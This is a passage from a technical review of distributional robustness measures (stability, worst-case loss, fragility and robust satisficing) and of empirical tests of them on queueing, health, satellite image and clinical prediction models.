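Stability over core variables has the same weakness. In the study of doctor's visits, Namkoong and colleagues put the predicted risks directly into the plug-in formula. If the predictions are too close together, the estimated stability is too high. The reasoning behind Li and colleagues' correction suggests a similar correction here, which subtracts λ times a weighted average from the estimated stability. The average is of the differences between observed and predicted losses, with weights exp(λμ(Z)) computed from the predicted risks.

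### The guarantee for certified subpopulation size

Li and colleagues estimate α* from the plug-in estimate of the worst-case loss, without the correction, and their guarantee applies only to that version.

The analyst first chooses a floor, the smallest share of interest. With high probability, either the true α* is below the floor, or the estimate is close to it in relative terms:

|α*/estimate − 1| ≤ U/E

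U is a margin such that the worst-case loss at any given share α is accurate to within U/α. E is the average amount by which predicted risks exceed the cut-off for the floor, counting cases below the cut-off as zero. (If the estimated α* is itself below the floor, its own cut-off applies.)

Suppose the floor is 5% and the worst 5% of cases have predicted risks that average 10 percentage points above the cut-off. Then E is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. If the worst-case loss at 5% is accurate to within 2 percentage points, U is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. The true α* is then within 20% of the estimate, so if the estimate is 25%, the true value is between 20% and 30%.

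A lower floor makes E smaller and the range wider. Li and colleagues conjecture that no method can avoid this, because small shares leave few cases to learn from. An α* below the floor is harmless in practice, because the model is then acceptable for even smaller groups than the analyst asked about.

### Reporting the uncertainty

Both plug-in estimates tend to be too optimistic, on average overstating stability and understating worst-case loss. The most useful limits for a safety decision are therefore a lower confidence limit on stability and an upper confidence limit on worst-case loss.

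When the threshold is above the largest observed cost, an analyst should report that the data cannot determine stability, rather than that it is infinite. The data can sometimes still give a lower limit. By the rule of three, a sample of 1,000 cases without a failure is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Raising the failure rate from 0.3% to 8.6% takes a shift of 0.21 nats, so the analyst can report a stability of at least 0.21 nats with 95% confidence. This is correct for the system in the example, whose true stability is 0.5. For costs that can take many values, a lower limit also requires an assumption about how high an unseen cost could be.

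At lower thresholds, how far to trust an estimate depends on how many cases effectively determine it. For CVaR, this number is αn. For stability, a standard measure is the squared sum of the weights exp(λR) divided by the sum of their squares. With 1,000 delays from system A, it is about 370 at a threshold of 14 minutes and 18 at a threshold of 18 minutes. A report could label the stability curve with these numbers and end the curve where they become too small.

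Analysts often bootstrap a confidence interval by resampling the data and recomputing the estimate many times. This works reasonably well when exp(λR) has a finite variance, but otherwise the interval can be badly misleading, because resampling cannot produce extreme costs that are missing from the sample. A simple check is to compute the estimate on random halves of the data. If the estimated stability is clearly higher on the halves than on the whole sample, the estimate would probably fall further with more data.

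To compare two systems, an analyst can run both on the same cases and compute an interval for the difference in their stability. The same cases are often difficult for both systems, so this interval can be much narrower than each system's separate interval suggests. If it includes zero, the data do not support ranking the systems at the chosen threshold.

The only real remedy for a poorly observed tail is more data, which some users can get much more easily than others. Namkoong and colleagues simulated 100,000 runs of each queueing policy and could have simulated more. A hospital with 240 patients in its worst 5% has to wait for new patients, or choose a larger share or a lower threshold for which it has enough records.

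## Choosing a decision by a target instead of a radius

The operator comparing systems A and B has only two options, both of them finished. Often the analyst instead has to pick one decision from a large set, such as how much stock to order or which parameters to give a model. Let R_x be the cost of decision x, and let τ be a target for its expected cost, which has the same role as the threshold y. There are three main ways to choose x:

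- In fixed-radius optimisation, the analyst sets a radius ρ and looks for the decision with the lowest worst-case loss within it.
- In radius maximisation, the analyst sets τ and looks for the decision that keeps the worst-case loss within τ over the largest possible radius.
- In robust satisficing, the analyst sets τ and looks for the decision whose expected cost exceeds it by the least per unit of shift.

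### Maximising the radius

Radius maximisation selects the decision with the highest stability at τ. Let ρ be its stability. Because stability and worst-case loss are inverses of each other, the same decision also minimises worst-case loss at radius ρ. Bertsimas, Na and colleagues (2023) likewise note in *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* that analysts can rewrite classical robust optimisation as a search for the largest uncertainty set that meets a target.

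The two methods therefore differ only in which number the user supplies, but this can matter a great deal in practice. *Strengthened and Faster Linear Approximation to Joint Chance Constraints with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2024) applies radius maximisation to chance constraints, which limit the probability that a plan breaks any of several requirements. For example, a power company may want its generating schedule to stay within all its safety limits with 95% probability, under every distribution in a Wasserstein ball around past data. The company states how much extra cost it will accept, and the program finds the plan that keeps the 95% guarantee over the largest ball.

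The planner could instead fix the ball and minimise the probability of a violation. Zhou and colleagues find that maximising the radius can be faster and more robust than this. It is probably faster because the constraints multiply the violation probability, but not the radius, by another unknown. Their linear approximation solved robustness-maximisation problems over 100 times faster than other convex approximations, with equally good solutions.

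### Fragility

Long, Sim and Zhou (2022), in *Robust Satisficing*, propose a different use of the target. They look for the decision x that allows the smallest k for which

E_Q[R_x] − τ ≤ k × d(Q, P) for every distribution Q

where d is the chosen distance. This k is the fragility of the decision. It is a rate, such as minutes of excess delay per nat of shift. When Q equals P the distance is zero, so the average cost on the data must be no more than τ. Long and colleagues suggest setting τ at some percentage above the lowest average cost that any decision achieves on the data.

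Yan, Zhou and Guo (2024), in *On the KL-Divergence-based Robust Satisficing Model*, show that with KL divergence the condition for every Q reduces to

k log E_P[exp(R/k)] ≤ τ

This is the first term of the dual formula for W(ρ), with λ = 1/k. For a normal cost the left-hand side is μ + s²/(2k), so the fragility is

k = s²/(2(τ − μ))

The table compares this with stability for two systems. System A's delays have a mean of 10 minutes and a standard deviation of 4, and system B's have a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2.

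| Target (minutes) | Stability, A (nats) | Stability, B (nats) | Fragility, A (minutes per nat) | Fragility, B (minutes per nat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 12.67 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 13 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 14 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 1.13 | 2.00 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

At a target of 14 minutes, the two systems have the same stability, but system A is twice as fragile as system B. The fragility ranking reverses at a target of 12.67 minutes, and the stability ranking reverses at 14 minutes. For any target between those values, radius maximisation selects system A and robust satisficing selects system B.

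Both measures come from the function λτ − log E_P[exp(λR)]. If τ is above the average cost, this function starts at zero, rises to a maximum and usually falls back through zero. Its maximum is the stability, and the value of λ at which it returns to zero is 1/k. (If the cost can never exceed the target, the function never returns to zero, and the fragility is zero.)

For normal costs, the shift with the highest excess per nat is four times as large as the shift that first reaches the target. With a target of 13 minutes, system A's worst-case delay reaches the target at 0.28 nats, but its fragility is determined at 1.13 nats, where that delay is 16 minutes. Fragility therefore gives more weight to large shifts than stability does, which favours system B because its delays vary less.

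For an operator with a target average delay of 13 minutes, the better system depends on the harm from exceeding the target and the size of the shifts that might occur. For shifts of up to 0.2 nats, system A's average delay stays below 12.6 minutes, while system B's can reach 13.3. If a contract imposes a penalty whenever the average passes 13, system A is the better choice for shifts of that size. System B is better if the harm grows with every extra minute and large shifts are plausible, because its worst-case delay at 2 nats is 16 minutes, compared with 18 for system A.

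Fragility also limits how often very high costs occur when conditions don't change. Yan and colleagues prove that the probability that the cost exceeds the target by more than a is at most exp(−a/k). With a target of 14 minutes, the probability of a delay above 22 minutes is at most 1.8% for system A and 0.03% for system B. Both true probabilities are much lower.

### Limits at every distance

With a fixed radius, losses outside the uncertainty set don't affect the choice of decision. Two decisions with the same worst-case loss inside the set count as equal, even if a slightly larger shift would be disastrous for one of them. Robust satisficing limits the expected cost under every distribution Q to τ + k × d(Q, P), so the limit rises with distance from P. Long and colleagues accept somewhat higher losses near P to get this protection further away.

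A stocking problem illustrates the difference. Suppose a company has ten stores, each of which could sell up to 100 units. Ordering a unit in advance costs 1, and an emergency order costs 2. The forecast is zero demand, and the distance from the forecast is the total demand. If the company guards against a total demand of up to 400 units, the best robust decision is to order nothing in advance, because most of the stock would be in the wrong stores. Radius maximisation with a target cost of 500 also leads the company to order nothing in advance, which keeps the cost within the target for any total demand up to 250 units. Robust satisficing with the same target leads the company to order 50 units in advance for every store, with a fragility of 1.

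| Demand | Cost if the company orders nothing | Cost if it orders 50 units per store |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 500 |
| 100 units at two stores, 50 at a third | 500 | 700 |
| 100 units at every store | 2,000 | 1,500 |

The company pays 500 even if nobody buys anything, and it misses the target whenever a single store sells more than 50 units. In return, it saves 500 if every store sells out.

With KL divergence, the guarantee for "every distribution Q" sets no finite limit on expected cost when Q includes an outcome missing from P. Long and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein distance for this reason.

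With a Wasserstein distance, however, the target can have much less effect on the choice. Under the earlier formula for convex losses, the worst-case loss rises by the maximum slope K for each unit of distance, so the fragility is K for every target above the average cost. When the operator measures distance between the delays themselves, systems A and B both have a fragility of 1 at any target above 12 minutes, so robust satisficing ranks them equally, although radius maximisation still favours system A.

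Robust satisficing then picks the decision with the smallest maximum slope among those whose average cost on the data is within the target. In one of Long and colleagues' investment problems, this means making the largest holding as small as possible while meeting a target return and a limit on CVaR. If both requirements are easy enough to meet, the solution divides the money equally, as it does with a very large Wasserstein ball.

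Long and colleagues also prove that fragility has three of the four properties of a coherent risk measure. It lacks the fourth because adding a constant to a loss need not add the same constant to its fragility. The increase brings the loss closer to the target and can make the fragility infinite. For a decision with several targets, they minimise a weighted sum of the fragilities. The user has to choose the weights, because the fragilities can have different units, such as excess minutes per nat and missed cases per nat.

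### When the methods lead to the same decisions

For a given target, let k*(τ) be the lowest fragility that any decision can achieve. Fixed-radius optimisation is then the same as choosing τ to minimise

τ + ρ × k*(τ)

*On the Equivalence and Performance of Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Satisficing* uses this to prove that the two methods share solutions in convex problems with a Wasserstein distance. If the cost is convex in the decision and the set of allowed decisions is convex, k*(τ) is a convex curve. Each target between the lowest average cost and the lowest achievable maximum cost then has a matching radius, equal to −1 divided by the slope of the curve at that target. At this radius, the robust satisficing decision for the target is also optimal for fixed-radius optimisation. The KL formulas have the same structure, so the argument also works for them.

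A user who sets a target in such a problem therefore implicitly chooses a radius. The user could check the target by computing this radius from the slope and comparing it with past shifts.

The matching radius may have several optimal decisions. In the stocking problem, suppose the radius limits the average total demand across a distribution's scenarios. The best decision is to order nothing if the radius is below 500 units and to stock every store fully if it is above 500. At exactly 500, all orders that give every store the same amount, from nothing to full stock, have the same worst-case cost. A small change in the radius can therefore switch the company from no stock to full stock, whereas raising the target from 500 to 600 only raises the order from 50 to 60 units per store.

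When the decision is a choice between separate options, robust satisficing can select one that no fixed radius would. An example by Wang and colleagues reduces to three options with average costs of −2, −1 and 0, where a negative cost is a profit. At small radii, their worst-case costs rise by 7, 5.5 and 3 per unit of distance. The option at −2 is best below a radius of 0.5, the option at 0 is best above it, and the option at −1 is never best. But robust satisficing selects the option at −1 when the target is between −1 and 0, because the option at 0 misses the target even without a shift and the option at −2 is more fragile. Radius maximisation cannot select it, because its choice is always best at some fixed radius.

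### Simulations of stock and investment decisions

Long and colleagues tested robust satisficing on two simulated problems. In the first, an investor divided money among ten stocks using 30 or 300 past returns, with a limit on CVaR. For the same average return on new data, robust satisficing often gave a lower CVaR than fixed-radius optimisation. The two methods performed about equally with 300 returns and a loose limit. In the second problem, a company stocked 20 stores using only five past records of demand. For the same spending on initial stock, robust satisficing led to lower average costs and fewer very high costs than fixed-radius optimisation.

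Both tests drew new data from the same distribution as the sample, so they measured protection against sampling error, not shift. The proof by Wang and colleagues also covers the stocking model, so for each target, some radius has a solution in common with it. The targets' advantage probably came from ties or from good solutions between the radii tested.

The simulations give better evidence that targets are easier to adjust. Results on new data jumped within a narrow range of radii and barely changed over wide ranges, but varied smoothly with the target. When the researchers widened the range of possible demand, the radii that worked well changed considerably, while the targets that worked well hardly changed as a percentage of the lowest average cost. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) reports that robust satisficing also generally did better on well-known data sets when researchers chose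 both the target and the radius by cross-validation.

### Tests with changed distributions

Yan and colleagues trained image classifiers on data in which the most common class had 100 times as many pictures as the rarest, then tested them on equal numbers from each class. With ten classes, ordinary training reached 52% accuracy on average and 15% on the worst class. Robust satisficing reached 62% and 50%, while training with CVaR reached 54% and 10%. But robust satisficing in this test allowed only the class shares to shift, whereas CVaR training normally allows any reweighting of the cases, so the gap may come more from the kind of shift allowed than from setting a target. On a similar data set with 100 classes, every method scored zero on the worst class.

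Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, derive guarantees for decisions chosen this way with a Wasserstein distance. The expected cost after a shift is at most τ plus k times the sum of two distances, one from the sample to its population and one from the population to the new distribution. This follows from the definition of fragility and the triangle inequality. If τ is 12, k is 1 and the distances are 0.5 and 1, the expected cost is at most 13.5. They also prove that the lowest achievable fragility never exceeds the maximum slope of the loss.

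Their bound on how far the chosen decision falls short of the best possible one is less useful. It grows as the target becomes more lenient, so it is no reason to prefer robust satisficing to ordinary training. It also shrinks slowly as the sample grows when the data have many dimensions.

They tested the method on a simulated linear regression with two coefficients, 2 and −1, and moved both towards zero to create a shift. Robust satisficing was about as accurate as ordinary training under small shifts and almost always more accurate under large ones. The test almost guaranteed this result, because in this problem robust satisficing finds the smallest coefficients that keep the average loss within the target. The researchers say they chose the shift with this tendency in mind. Moving the coefficients away from zero would probably have made robust satisficing less accurate than ordinary training.

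In the same experiment, fixed-radius optimisation was about as accurate as robust satisficing when each had its best setting. When the settings were off by up to 15%, the squared error could reach 0.30 with a radius but only about 0.125 with a target. Each target in this problem has a radius that produces the same model, so the difference comes from whether the 15% is measured on the radius or on the target. Using a target is still a practical advantage for someone who has to guess the setting.

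### Knowing the size or the direction of a shift

In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) derive bounds that show when each method helps. For ordinary training, the part of the bound that depends on the shift is L times the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions, where L is the maximum slope of the loss. Fixed-radius optimisation replaces this distance with the shorter one from the edge of the uncertainty set to the new distribution. Robust satisficing keeps the whole distance but multiplies it by the fragility k instead of L.

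For example, let L be 2, the radius 3 and the fragility 1. The table shows the part of each bound that depends on the shift.

| Size of the shift | Ordinary training | Fixed radius | Robust satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 20 | 14 | 10 |

The fixed radius gives the lower figure for shifts below 6, and robust satisficing does for shifts above 6. The table does not include either method's penalty for robustness, which grows with the radius or the target.

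The researchers then gave both methods the same information about the shift. Fixed-radius optimisation has the advantage when the size is known but the direction is not, because the user can set the radius to that size. Robust satisficing can have the tighter bound when the direction is known but the user greatly underestimates the size. The researchers consider a direct comparison uninformative when nothing is known about the shift, because there is then no principled way to set either the radius or the target.

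Simulations of a company ordering two products agreed with the theory, although a lower upper bound on the loss does not guarantee a lower loss. In a stocking problem where demand rose by an uncertain amount, robust satisficing led to lower costs when initial orders were cheap and the company had greatly underestimated the rise. This advantage shrank as initial orders became more expensive, and it reversed when the company overestimated the rise.

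Ma, Lu and Long (2026) reach a similarly mixed verdict in *From Optimization to Satisficing*, which considers a seller who does not know how much a buyer would pay. The seller has a reference distribution of buyers' valuations and can set a price at random. Fixed-radius optimisation maximises the lowest expected revenue within a Wasserstein ball, while robust satisficing starts from a revenue target. Both methods lead to the same family of random prices, and their solutions coincide exactly when the radius and the target satisfy a certain condition.

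In simulations with new valuations, robust satisficing earned the seller more than fixed-radius optimisation when most buyers had low valuations, or when plentiful data made the uncertainty small. Fixed-radius optimisation earned more in the other cases, so a seller who expects buyers to have higher valuations than before has little reason to switch to a target. Under a condition on the reference distribution, robust satisficing left buyers better off, because it sold more often to those with low valuations.

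All of these methods apply the target to an average over many cases. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) instead limits how far the cost can exceed the target in a single case, and the limit grows in proportion to the error in that case's prediction. This suits a one-off decision, because a target met on average can still be missed by a wide margin in any one case.

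### The dispute over info-gap theory

Operations researchers had argued about maximising the tolerable deviation well before robust satisficing appeared. In Ben-Haim's info-gap decision theory, the user starts from a best estimate of an unknown quantity, surrounds it with regions of increasing size, and prefers the decision that meets a performance requirement throughout the largest region. This is radius maximisation, usually applied to an unknown quantity rather than a distribution.

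*A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* (Sniedovich, 2010) argues that the model is simply a stability radius and also a case of Wald's maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is best. Suppose each pair of a decision and a region scores the region's size if the decision meets the requirement throughout the region, and zero otherwise. Applying maximin to these scores then means finding the largest region in which the requirement always holds. *Debunking Info-Gap decision theory* proves the link with stability radii by a single substitution.

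Sniedovich's more serious objection is that a stability radius measures robustness only around the estimate. Info-gap theory is meant for severe uncertainty, in which the estimate may be little more than a guess and the truth could be far away. A decision can therefore be very robust near a bad estimate and still fail over most of the other possibilities, including the true one.

According to Sniedovich, Ben-Haim argues in his 2010 book that the info-gap model differs from maximin and from the models used in robust control, and he presents the theory as a response to surprises in economic life. Sniedovich, an opponent, gives this account in *The Mobile Radius of Stability Theorem* and rejects both claims.

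Sniedovich is right about the mathematics. The two methods still differ in practice, because a user of maximin normally fixes the set of possibilities in advance, while info-gap theory returns the size of the set. This is the difference between fixing a radius and maximising it, and maximising the radius does not improve a bad estimate.

The objection to the starting point also applies to distributional stability, since every distance is measured from P. If system A's true mean delay is 12 minutes and the operator's estimate of 10 came from a few lucky days, A's stability at a threshold of 14 minutes is 0.125 nats instead of 0.5. System B, which appeared tied with A, is then four times as stable. Robust satisficing has the same weakness, because its limit covers distant distributions but still depends on the distance from P and on costs estimated under P.

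The objection is much weaker when P comes from thousands of recent records, because the analyst can put a confidence interval on the stability, which is impossible when P is a guess. The objection is strongest for a new product, a new country or a policy for the distant future, where the data may come from very different conditions. In those cases, collecting some data from the new setting is likely to be more useful than refining the measure of distance.

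Sniedovich's criticism that the analysis is local applies only partly to stability. The search for the smallest harmful shift extends as far from P as necessary, so a high stability value rules out failure over a wide range of distributions. However, stability does not describe performance beyond the nearest failure. Plotting the whole worst-case curve shows this, and fragility summarises the curve in one number.

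In a broader form of robust satisficing, a planner looks for policies that do acceptably well across many possible futures. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) discusses whether this advice seems plausible only because people tacitly assign probabilities to those futures, which deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out. The same question applies to radius maximisation. Preferring the system that fails only under a larger shift makes most sense if larger shifts are less likely, or at least if harmful shifts of a given size are about equally likely for both systems. An operator with records of past shifts can check this. An operator without such records is making an assumption about probabilities, even though the formula contains none.

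## How well the measures predict performance under real shifts

A robustness measure is useful if the systems it ranks highest on old data also hold up best when conditions change. Several groups have tested whether measures do this, using a simulated queue, a health survey and satellite images. Each test compared only three or four systems, so luck may explain part of any success. With three systems, a random guess picks the worst one a third of the time.

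### Scheduling jobs in a queue

Namkoong and colleagues simulated a single server that handles three types of job. The cost of a job is the square of the time it spends in the system, multiplied by 1, 3 or 6 depending on its type. R is the total cost of one run, which lasts 100 units of time. They compared three policies for choosing the next job:

- First-in-first-out serves jobs in order of arrival.
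- The generalised c-mu rule takes the oldest job of each type and multiplies the rate at which its cost is rising by the service rate for that type. It serves the job with the highest result. The rule is optimal in theory when the server is close to full capacity.
- A deep Q-network, a neural network trained by trial and error on the simulator, picks the type of job with the best predicted outcome.

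The researchers ran each policy 100,000 times under the training conditions and computed its stability at a threshold of 3,720.66. The last column of the table gives the stability of an exponential cost with the same average.

| Policy | Average cost | Stability (nats) | Stability of an exponential cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised c-mu rule | 1,929 | 0.212 | 0.272 |
| Deep Q-network | 1,862 | 0.157 | 0.306 |
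| First-in-first-out | 2,346 | 0.039 | 0.125 |

The Q-network would be the most stable policy if stability depended only on average cost. However, its stability is about half that of an exponentially distributed cost with the same average, while the c-mu rule's is 78% by the same comparison. The Q-network therefore performs better on ordinary runs but has a heavier tail of bad ones.

Namkoong and colleagues then changed the simulator in five ways: arrival rates rose steadily, jumped suddenly, or went up and down in cycles; service rates fell steadily; or arrivals rose while service slowed. The c-mu rule kept using the original service rates, even when these were out of date. It was still much more robust than the Q-network, as expected from the stability values. The researchers report these results as plots of cost over time. They warn that stability is "no panacea", because it could be a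 poor guide to the differences between the policies when a shift did not resemble the worst-case reweighting.

Most of the simulated shifts were severe. The cost axes run to about 6,000 for slower service and for cyclical arrivals, and to about 60,000 when rising arrivals and slower service occur together, all well above the threshold. The test therefore supports the ranking, but it doesn't check whether it takes a shift of about 0.212 nats to double the cost in practice.

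The result is less surprising given that theory already favoured the c-mu rule in heavy congestion and that the researchers made the Q-network switch to first-in-first-out whenever a queue grew longer than ten jobs. They added the switch because a network cannot learn about queues of unlimited length, but it means that a surge in demand turns the Q-network into the least stable of the three policies. The stability measure detected this weakness from runs without any surge, which is a real success. The result is weak evidence about learned policies in general, since this network had only two hidden layers of four units each.

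The stability values may also be too high. Service times are exponential and costs grow with the square of time, so without the cut-off at 100 time units, the cost distribution would have a heavier-than-exponential tail and every policy's true stability would be zero. The cut-off keeps the true values above zero, but they could still be lower than the estimates because 100,000 simulations may miss rare, very costly runs.

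### The same reversal under both measures

Namkoong and colleagues also ranked the policies by CVaR and by worst-case cost over a KL ball. The CVaR ranking changed with the share α, and the worst-case ranking changed with the radius ρ. But the c-mu rule was the most stable policy at every threshold they plotted, from 3,000 to 4,000, which they present as an advantage of measuring stability.

This argument fails for the KL ball. The stability ranking also reverses, at a threshold below the plotted range, and the two worst-case curves cross at the corresponding radius, which is below 0.157 nats. At 0.157 nats, the Q-network's worst-case cost has reached 3,721 and the c-mu rule's is still lower.

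If we fit a bell curve to each policy's average cost and stability, the curves cross at about 0.007 nats and a cost of about 2,260. Real queueing costs are skewed, so this estimate is rough, but it shows how the two plots could give such different impressions. The plot of worst-case cost has a logarithmic axis that starts at 0.001 nats, which leaves plenty of room for small radii. The stability plot starts at a cost more than 50% above the average cost of the two better policies.

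CVaR uses a different uncertainty set, so its ranking can change at a different point. The certified subpopulation size, the stability measure that matches CVaR, would show the same change.

Given the reversal, an operator is better off with the Q-network if conditions stay very close to those in the simulator, and with the c-mu rule otherwise.

### Predicting doctor's visits in later years

The researchers used the health survey to test the measures on real shifts. The boosted trees (built with LightGBM), the logistic regression and the random forest all had error rates of about 15% on data from 2015. The researchers trained each model on 80% of the 2015 data, and used 10% to adjust its predicted probabilities, 5% to fit a second model that predicts errors from the core variables Z, and the last 5% to compute stability.

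The core variables included working hours, health status, nights in hospital, gaps in insurance and home visits by health professionals. LightGBM was the least stable of the three models at every threshold plotted, from 30% to 50% error, and the only one whose accuracy fell substantially in later years. Changing the cut-off for predicting a visit would not have solved the problem, because LightGBM also did badly on AUC, which measures only how well a model ranks people by risk.

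The researchers traced the failure to LightGBM relying too heavily on the number of home visits, whose distribution changed a great deal over the years. Home visits were among the core variables, so the analysis covered this shift. But an analyst in 2015 would have had to pick that variable out of 396 without knowing that its distribution was about to change.

The result was less clear with a second, shorter list of core variables. This list kept home visits, dropped several variables on insurance and spending, and added Medicaid enrolment and retirement. Logistic regression now looked more stable than the random forest, yet the two performed about equally well in later years. This is consistent with the definition of stability, since the shift that occurred need not have been the smallest harmful one. But it means that a moderate gap in stability is a poor reason to prefer one model to another.

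The choice of loss mattered more than the choice between a threshold and a radius. Namkoong and colleagues also computed CVaR and the KL worst case for each person's log loss, which penalises confident wrong answers. CVaR ranked LightGBM well ahead of logistic regression, although logistic regression actually performed better, and the KL worst case did not predict the ranking well either. Both measures ranked the models correctly when applied to the conditional risk given Z.

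| Loss used | Measure | Ranking of LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or right, for each person | Any of the three | Best, because only average error counts |
| Log loss, for each person | CVaR | Well ahead of logistic regression |
| Error rate given Z | Stability, CVaR and KL worst case | Worst, as in the later data |

The agreement in the last row is partly by construction, because the KL worst case is the inverse of KL stability. It still shows that a user who prefers to set a radius would have reached the right answer using the same core variables.

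### Satellite images and warfarin doses

Li and colleagues tested their worst-case subpopulation measure on satellite photographs, which a network sorts into 62 types of building or land use. The training set had 76,863 images taken up to 2013. They computed the measure on 11,483 other images from the same period, then checked it against 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018.

They compared four networks. Three were first trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Two of these were DenseNets, one with ordinary training and the other trained by invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which penalises features that work differently in different settings. The third, DPN-68, had a different architecture. The fourth network was based on CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. The researchers adapted CLIP with WiSE-FT, which averages a network's weights from before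 and after it learns the new task.

By average log loss on the older images, the IRM network was the best choice. The worst-case loss pointed to CLIP. With subpopulations defined by place, time and cloud cover, CLIP's worst-case loss was much lower than that of the other three, and its lead grew as the subpopulations got smaller. The later images supported this choice:

| Network | Accuracy, to 2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Accuracy, Africa 2016–2018 | Loss, to 2013 | Loss, 2016–2018 | Loss, Africa 2016–2018 |
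|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61% | 56% | 38% | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.08 |
| DenseNet, ordinary | 61% | 53% | 33% | 2.78 | 3.50 | 5.41 |
| DenseNet, IRM | 59% | 51% | 31% | 2.44 | 2.94 | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 53% | 31% | 2.75 | 3.55 | 5.61 |

This is a good result, since the method used no later images. However, the researchers included CLIP because earlier work had already shown that it was robust, including on this collection of images. The test confirms that the measure can identify a robust network, but a harder test would use networks whose robustness was unknown.

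CLIP's lead is also much larger in loss than in accuracy. A network that gave all 62 categories the same probability would have a log loss of ln 62, or 4.13. In Africa, the other three networks all had a higher loss than that, even though they chose the right category about a third of the time, so they must have been very confident in many of their wrong answers. Worst-case log loss favours less confident networks, so the worst-case error rate is also useful to someone who only needs the right category.

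The best network was right on only 38% of the later African images. Some of this weakness may predate 2013, because the 61% accuracy on earlier images is an average over all regions.

Li and colleagues had no data from later warfarin patients to check their results against. They compared linear regression with ridge regression, random forests and XGBoost (boosted trees), and let Z include every recorded characteristic. The linear model's worst-case loss closely matched the others' at every subpopulation size, down to 5%. They conclude that a clinic can use the linear model, since it is the simplest. That is a sensible choice among the four, but all four did much worse on small subpopulations than on average. Because such different models share this weakness, the cause may be information missing from the records, in which case changing the model would not help. Like Blanchet and colleagues'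 work on income and COVID-19 data, the experiment is useful for finding groups in existing data on which models perform poorly. Only data from new clinics or later years could show whether the models' ranking holds there.

### Trials of robust training

If worst-case distributions resemble real shifts, training a model against them should improve its results on new data. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, looked for this benefit in hospital records. They predicted deaths, long stays and readmissions for 212,140 patients in one database, and deaths in intensive care for 21,139 and 30,680 patients in two others. They grouped patients by age, sex, or race and ethnicity, and compared ordinary training with training a separate model for each group, sampling the groups equally, choosing settings by the worst group's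 result, and several forms of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO).

With few exceptions, no method beat ordinary training on all the patients together. For predicting deaths in the largest database, choosing settings by the worst group's AUC raised the overall AUC by about 0.007 but did not improve the worst group's. DRO made the predicted risks slightly more accurate for patients aged 75 to 90, but when the groups were based on age, it made predictions worse for younger patients. For readmissions, no method improved on ordinary training.

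The test patients came from the same databases as the training patients, so the study did not include a shift to a new hospital. Its results are still relevant to shifts in the groups' shares, because the average loss in any mix of the groups is a weighted average of the groups' own losses. A method that lowers no group's loss therefore cannot lower the average for any mix. DRO probably had little to gain from giving some groups more weight because a flexible model can fit young and old patients at the same time. Pfohl and colleagues suggest collecting more data on the groups for which a model performs poorly, or collecting less noisy data.

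Later studies tested robust training on real shifts and were no more encouraging. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations, using census and traffic data. The ranking of methods changed from one shift to another. DRO results varied widely with the settings, and methods designed for fairness or for rare classes did about as well as the ordinary XGBoost model they started from. The expanded version, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, covers 45 methods and again finds robust methods no better than ordinary ones.

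Namkoong's slides for the talk *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* describe an analysis of 10,000 DRO models that helps to explain these failures. The type of model, such as trees or a linear classifier, mattered far more than the uncertainty set. A set that helped predict who had public health insurance did not necessarily help predict income. Even in the worst state, where DRO should improve accuracy, it did not do so reliably.

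The worst-case distributions did not match any real change, as Namkoong found by comparing the worst case for a model trained in California with data from other states. The researchers also trained boosted trees directly on the KL worst-case distribution. The trees became more accurate in the worst of 50 states but much less accurate overall, so most states lost accuracy for protection they did not need.

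Namkoong recommends basing uncertainty sets on observed shifts, and considers DRO useful when one can describe the possible shifts in a few words, such as changes in the shares of demographic groups. Choosing the right variables to let shift remains difficult. When the researchers let only the variables that had changed most shift, performance still varied a lot with the number of variables they included.

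These failures matter less when the measures are used for evaluation, because an unrealistic worst case doesn't make any model less accurate. To compare two finished models, the worst case only has to rank them correctly, and the c-mu rule and CLIP both outperformed their alternatives under shifts that the calculation hadn't included.

### Whether inputs or outcomes change

Measures defined on Z, including those in the health survey and the satellite tests, don't account for changes in outcomes when the inputs stay the same. The method in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, by Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, can show how much of a past drop in performance came from such changes.

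An input with frequency p in the old setting and q in the new one has a weight in the shared mix of inputs proportional to pq/(p + q), so inputs that are rare in either setting get little weight. Suppose model A is deployed in a new region, where the small group's share is 60% instead of 20% and the error rates are 5 percentage points higher in both groups. The shared mix is then 64% large group and 36% small group.

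| Step | Average error rate |
|---|---|
| Old mix, old error rates | 10% |
| Shared mix, old error rates | 14% |
| Shared mix, new error rates | 19% |
| New mix, new error rates | 25% |

Changes in the mix account for 4 + 6 = 10 percentage points of the rise, and changed outcomes account for the other 5. A stability analysis based on the groups' shares would have predicted an error rate of 20% for this mix, but the real rate is 25%.

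With many variables, nobody can list the frequency of every input, so the method trains a classifier to predict whether a case comes from the old or new setting and derives the weights from its predicted probabilities. This takes some labelled cases from the new setting, though fewer than training a new model would. In one of the paper's examples, a model that predicts employment was right for 70% of people in West Virginia but only 61% in Maryland. Namkoong's slides attribute a change in outcomes between the two states to education, which the model did not use.

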